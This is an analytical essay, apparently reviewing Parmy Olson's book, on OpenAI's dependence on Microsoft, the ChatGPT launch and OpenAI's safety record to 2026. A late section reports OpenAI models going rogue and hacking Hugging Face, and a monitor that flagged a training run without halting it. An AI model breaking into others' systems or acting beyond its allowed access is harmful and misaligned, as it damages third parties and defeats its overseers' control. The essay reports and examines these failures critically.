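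Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign, so Microsoft did not create the revolt. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that he had feared they were "all going to leave en masse" and that the worst outcome for him would have been for them to join a competitor. His offer gave them a way to leave without losing money, and very few companies could have afforded to make such an offer.

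Microsoft also helped to choose the new directors. Altman consulted Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about candidates by text message. Nadella rejected Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. According to GeekWire, he said at the trial that both had ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI. He added that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. The board did not always follow Microsoft's advice. The economist Larry Summers joined even though Smith thought it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on him.

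So Microsoft had influence over the appointments but no veto. The messages still support Olson's argument better than anything in her account of the partnership. The charity's directors owed their duty to humanity, and a candidate's links with Microsoft's competitors had no bearing on whether she could carry it out.

The evidence that Microsoft did not control OpenAI varies in strength. Brockman had pointed out in 2019 that OpenAI could refuse licences, but it was unlikely to do so often when it had to hit a revenue target to get its next investment. The agreements gave OpenAI a stronger protection. Microsoft had accepted that it would lose access to later models if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had built AGI.

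Microsoft was also becoming dependent on OpenAI. In April 2022, as he prepared to invest the $10 billion, Nadella wrote to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. Nadella told the court that his company could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams went short of computing power. He called the investment a "one-way door" and said that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In August 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI.

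The two companies needed each other, but at first OpenAI needed Microsoft more. In 2019 Microsoft could have written off a billion dollars, while OpenAI had no other source of money and computing power on that scale. Olson's phrase about "serving the interests of Microsoft" best fits 2021 to 2023, when OpenAI was planning its work around the next investment. It fits less well after that, because ChatGPT gave OpenAI its own customers and investors.

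### The end of exclusivity

Olson returned to the partnership in September 2025, when the companies announced a preliminary deal on restructuring OpenAI. In *OpenAI's $100 Billion Pivot Blurs Its Mission More*, Olson (2025) mocked the months of talks that had led to "an agreement about an agreement", but thought it would help OpenAI become more independent, which she wrote it had been trying to do for "the better part of two years". The headline is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of her book's argument, that Microsoft's interests displaced the mission, because a looser hold should then have made the mission clearer. By 2025, though, OpenAI had other investors who wanted returns just as much.

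Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board, but that its existing approval rights let it block the restructuring. OpenAI needed to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure money from SoftBank, so Microsoft was in a strong position to bargain.

OpenAI (2025) published the final terms on 28 October. Microsoft received its 27 per cent stake and rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models built after AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to confirm it. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Six days later OpenAI, which had already begun renting computing from other suppliers, signed a seven-year contract with Amazon for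 $38 billion. Its new commitment to Azure was more than six times as large.

The change in the AGI terms matters most for Olson's argument because the nonprofit lost its power to withhold the most important technology from its largest investor. That power was one of the few safeguards written into the commercial deal.

On 27 April 2026 the companies ended the exclusivity. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would still run to 2032, but that OpenAI could now license the same technology to others and sell all its products on any cloud. Azure remains the primary cloud, and new products normally appear there first. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue until 2030, whether or not it builds AGI by then, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The Information reported that these payments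 cannot exceed $38 billion in total. OpenAI would reach that limit after $190 billion of revenue, about nine times its 2025 revenue.

Microsoft has also been loosening its ties to OpenAI. Dellinger (2026) writes in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* that the company decided to show it could build superintelligence on its own. In the summer of 2025 Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, proposed paying OpenAI's rival Anthropic for models to improve the Copilot assistant in Office. "At the time, that was heresy," he said later. Copilot now divides its work among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

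### Whether OpenAI could have avoided it

Olson thinks OpenAI might not have found the money elsewhere, and Nadella's testimony gives her some support. He said Microsoft had backed OpenAI when other possible investors had passed, as Quartz (2026) reported. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody has produced evidence of a rival billion-dollar offer from 2019. Amazon and Google had supplied OpenAI with computing, which is a much smaller commitment.

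OpenAI's hurry also limited its choices. In Olson's account, as Publishers Weekly summarises it, Altman turned to Microsoft because he believed it would be best for humanity if OpenAI built AGI as soon as possible. Someone who believes that will accept terms that a more patient negotiator would refuse.

Anthropic is the natural comparison, since Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 to found it. It has taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, rents computing from both and sells its models through both. This supports Olson's view that a leading laboratory needs large technology companies. It also suggests that a laboratory need not depend on only one of them, because it can turn to a second supplier if the first asks for too much. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, however, because Anthropic raised most of its money after ChatGPT had shown investors how much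 language models could earn, whereas in 2019 OpenAI was asking for a billion dollars based on research results.

OpenAI probably did need a cloud company's money, but it may not have needed to accept every term. Scott was alarmed about Google in June 2019, and Nadella wanted the deal, so OpenAI had bargaining power. It might have held out for the right to rent machines elsewhere when Azure ran short, or for an exception to the merger veto for the Charter's promise to help a safer rival. That exception would have affected Microsoft only if OpenAI fell behind. Amodei had asked for the promise to be protected, and Altman had agreed, but the deal closed without that protection.

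## The launch of ChatGPT and the safety mission

By the spring of 2022, Microsoft had been funding OpenAI's research for almost three years, but few people outside the industry had heard of OpenAI. That began to change in April, when it released DALL-E 2, a program that draws what a user describes. In *Hello, ChatGPT*, Olson follows the company from that release to the summer of 2023 and makes her harshest judgement of how Microsoft's money had affected it.

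### DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 is a diffusion model. In training, such a model adds random noise to pictures until they are unrecognisable, then learns to remove it step by step. To make a new picture, it starts from noise and removes it to match the user's words. People on Twitter competed to produce the strangest images, but OpenAI knew that the program had faults. When asked for pictures of chief executives, it drew almost only white men. The researchers tried removing sexualised pictures of women from the training data, but this cut the number of women in the data "by quite a lot", according to Murati, then head of research and product.

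OpenAI released the program in stages. About 400 people, mostly employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, tried it first, and OpenAI barred them from publicly sharing the realistic portraits it made. OpenAI then admitted people from a waiting list of about a million, and opened the program to everyone five months after the launch. Still, one person who worked on safety testing told Wired that OpenAI seemed to be showing the technology off while there was "so much room for harm right now". Olson writes that a nonprofit devoted to safe AI was becoming one of the most aggressive companies on the market. The staged release is weak evidence for her claim, but the launch of ChatGPT is better evidence because OpenAI opened it to the public on the first day.

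### A "low-key research preview"

In early November 2022 OpenAI's managers told staff that they would launch a chatbot within a few weeks. They had heard rumours that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was working on one. OpenAI already had the language model it needed, GPT-3.5. Its leaders assured staff that this would be a "low-key research preview" and not a product launch. Some employees were still uneasy because they could not tell how the public might misuse such a fluent model. Others, including some who worked on safety, did not know about the launch.

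The chatbot often got facts wrong. When the researchers made it more cautious, it refused questions it could have answered correctly, so they decided against the extra caution. Olson writes that they "calibrated it to sound more authoritative". This goes a little further than one of her listed sources, OpenAI's launch announcement, which described a choice about how often the model should decline to answer. In either account, users received wrong answers in confident prose.

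ChatGPT went online on 30 November. OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. More than a million did, and after two months it had 30 million registered users. The bets show that OpenAI had a much smaller audience in mind when it judged the risks. If each user had one conversation, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about once among 100,000 users and about 300 times among 30 million.

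Helen Toner, one of the directors who later dismissed Altman, told the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Managers who saw the launch as a small demonstration of a model they already had might in good faith have thought it too minor for the board. But the directors' job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its commercial interests, and they had no say in the release that did most to turn it into a business.

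Later evidence raises doubts about what Altman told colleagues regarding other safety checks. At the 2026 trial, Murati testified that he had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the New Yorker's profile, recounts that in the autumn of 2023 Sutskever sent fellow directors about seventy pages of messages and notes alleging that Altman had deceived the board about safety protocols. Neither account shows that Altman deliberately hid ChatGPT from the board.

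### The case for releasing early

OpenAI releases models in stages and learns from public use how safe they are, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Altman argued that hundreds of employees had already tested ChatGPT and that people needed to get used to AI gradually, as a swimmer gets used to cold water. A much stronger model, GPT-4, was nearly finished. If OpenAI had held everything back until GPT-4 was ready, the public would have faced a larger change with less warning.

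The argument for releasing ChatGPT to the public has considerable merit. About three hours after Altman announced it, one user pointed out that teachers could no longer set take-home essays. Testing inside OpenAI would not have prepared schools for that, whereas the release gave them some months to think about it before GPT-4 arrived. Olson reports this argument, but she also traces the policy to Altman's years of advising start-ups to ship early and improve their products from users' reactions. She describes this as using the public as guinea pigs.

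The argument is weaker for faults a company has already found. OpenAI did not need a million users to discover that ChatGPT made things up. The policy also relies on each failure being small enough to fix afterwards. That was reasonable to assume in 2022, because a chatbot that could only write text might mislead or offend people but could not act on its own.

### Google, Bing and the race

Olson treats ChatGPT's launch as a turning point because of how OpenAI and its competitors responded to its success. On 14 March 2023, the day Anthropic released its chatbot Claude, OpenAI launched GPT-4 and sold access to it through a $20 monthly subscription. Olson gives an estimate that subscriptions brought in $200 million that year, twice the revenue goal Murati recorded for 2022. The product team also invited businesses to pay for the underlying technology. Safety staff were struggling to check the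 surge in traffic for abusive requests, and Olson describes a growing divide between them and the product team.

Two years before ChatGPT's launch, Google had built a similar chatbot, Meena, and kept it private. Within weeks of the launch, Google's executives declared a "code red". Advertising supplied more than 80 per cent of the $258 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, made in 2021, much of it from people clicking on ads in search results. A chatbot that gives a single direct answer leaves them little reason to click. Executives nonetheless gave the teams behind YouTube, Gmail and other large products only months to add generative AI, software that produces new text or images. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge, although he had spent years trying to get DeepMind out of Google.

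Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft announced that OpenAI's latest model would power Bing, its search engine, which had about 6 per cent of the market. Nadella told an interviewer he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. Both companies had published examples that contained mistakes. Bard got a fact about the James Webb telescope wrong, and Bing misstated the earnings of the clothing retailer Gap. Soon afterwards the Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

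Bing supports Olson's view that large companies drove the haste, but Google's earlier behaviour does not. She acknowledges that Google's bureaucracy and its fear for its business had "protected the world from some of the risks that OpenAI had now introduced". David Price, whose review of the book alibazdar reposted, found her explanation of Google's slowness convincing, if conventional. Her explanation implies that a company's size matters less than what it has to lose. Google waited because a chatbot might ruin its search business, whereas Microsoft had a tiny share of search and little to lose by taking the risk. OpenAI, with fewer than 200 AI researchers to Google's nearly 5,000, moved before either.

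One of Olson's remedies is breaking up Google, which she told Hendrix could create a more competitive market and keep the company's power in check. It might do both, but the remedy is less attractive because, in her own account, competition ended Google's caution.

### Whether Microsoft was behind it

Olson concludes that the merger of Google's laboratories served Google's fight with a rival, just as OpenAI's mission had come to serve Microsoft. Yet nobody in her account of the ChatGPT launch reports that Microsoft asked for it. She attributes the launch to Altman's belief in shipping early and the rumours about Anthropic. If OpenAI had meant to please its largest investor, it would presumably have hoped for more than 100,000 users and planned how to charge them. ChatGPT's success also made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Ben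 Thompson discussed with Altman whether becoming a consumer technology company had made OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft untenable.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did to stay ahead of other laboratories, rather than to serve Microsoft. Microsoft did benefit, since it got a new version of Bing, and OpenAI was already seeking revenue in 2022, partly to keep Microsoft's investment coming.

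Anthropic fits especially poorly into a story about corporate giants. In November 2022 it was a start-up whose founders included people who had pressed OpenAI hardest on safety. OpenAI hurried because of only a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot, and Anthropic did not release Claude until more than three months after ChatGPT.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which Olson presents as an attempt to address mission drift. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led the team. They had four years to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of its computing resources.

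The team lasted ten months. OpenAI dissolved it almost immediately after Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his researchers had been "struggling for compute" (Lawfare) and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Many of their colleagues followed. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had worked on the dangers of AGI and had left, including co-founder John Schulman. Miles Brundage, who led a team on policy for the company and society at large, left in October (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*).

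These events came too late for Olson's book, but they support her argument better than the launch of ChatGPT does. OpenAI had gone to Microsoft because it needed compute to build AGI safely. Once OpenAI had the compute, the team responsible for the safety of the most powerful systems could not get enough of it. Leike blamed OpenAI's leaders and their priorities, though, and did not accuse Microsoft of taking the compute away.

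Lawfare overstated its case in concluding that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI still had its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, and it published safety reports with its major launches. But by 2026, the employee who had led the drafting of the current framework had lost faith in the company's approach.

### OpenAI's safety record in 2026

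In February 2026 the researcher Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a New York Times essay that compared the company's mistakes to Facebook's, according to 10News' *AI safety shake-up*. That July, OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models, Fortune reported. OpenAI tightened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but didn't shut it down, and two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run, according to David Robinson's essay in The Atlantic, as summarised in 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*.

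Robinson had overseen the safety reports for twelve launches of OpenAI's most advanced models. He resigned in October and told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). In his essay, he responded to Altman's case for early release, writing that iterative deployment "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that those failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage along with OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures.

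In three and a half years, Robinson had not, to his knowledge, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing a reactor meltdown. He wants AI companies to borrow those industries' methods, which add layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also wants better ways to confirm that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones.

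He is right that the old assumption no longer holds. An AI agent that can break into another company's computers may do serious damage before its developer has learned anything. Because the model that set off the alarm was still in training, even the most cautious release policy would not have prevented that failure. OpenAI needed better control of what happened inside its laboratory.

Altman has conceded part of this. "We clearly had some missteps as a company," he told TIME in August, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). In September Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. He wrote at the time that there was a real risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future, a warning Robinson quoted in his essay, according to 新智元.

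### What Olson means by safety

Olson's book is mostly about other dangers. In her summary of it, she lists software that makes things up, reinforces prejudice, invades privacy and displaces workers. In chapter 13 she describes Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy artist whose name became a popular prompt on Stable Diffusion, a rival to DALL-E 2. People could get pictures in his style without paying him. Olson told Hendrix that she was also worried about companion chatbots, after interviewing teenagers who spent five to seven hours a day on Character.ai.

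Secrecy troubles her most, because outsiders cannot look for these harms if they do not know how a company built its model. OpenAI refused to give details of DALL-E 2's training data, arguing that the details would help bad actors copy the model. The refusal also kept artists from finding out whether OpenAI had used their work.

Olson takes the idea that AI might cause a catastrophe much less seriously. She ends the chapter by complaining that governments were listening to "a well-financed group of louder voices: the AI doomers" instead of to researchers who had warned about bias. Kirkus Reviews likewise called the prospect of human annihilation "sensational" and praised her vivid examples of racist and sexist results.

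Price thought this attitude distorted the book. In his reading, Olson treats anyone who fears large-scale harm as either a crank or a cynic who wants to distract people from bias. He replied that nobody really knows what goes on inside large language models, so nobody can rule out harms such as an AI system taking over critical infrastructure. He agreed that bias matters, but called it a "non sequitur" to insist on choosing between the two concerns.

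Olson does not seem to have replied to him directly, but her interviews suggest an answer. She told Hendrix that bias remained unsolved, citing a recent test in which models from companies such as Google and Microsoft did badly on fairness. She also thought the critics who warned about bias had become harder to hear, though she acknowledged that this might only reflect her own social media feed. Two real dangers can still compete for politicians' time. She also distrusted the talk of AGI because it reminded her of religion. One former believer had described it to her as "rapture for nerds", always five or ten years away.

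The point about attention is a reasonable argument for paying more attention to bias, but it does not show that catastrophe is unlikely. The comparison with religion is much less convincing now. Agents that hack other companies resemble Price's example much more than anything on Olson's list, and a member of the nonprofit's board is among the people now warning about loss of control.

Olson also told Hendrix that Altman and Hassabis had worried about corporate control of AI and not about "killer robots". For Altman, at least, that is only half true. Price quotes a tweet from July 2014, well before OpenAI existed, in which he wrote that AI would be "either the best or the worst thing ever". Olson's case against the technology companies would have been stronger if she had taken that fear seriously, because if AI could be the worst thing ever, it matters a great deal who controls it and how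 much they hurry.
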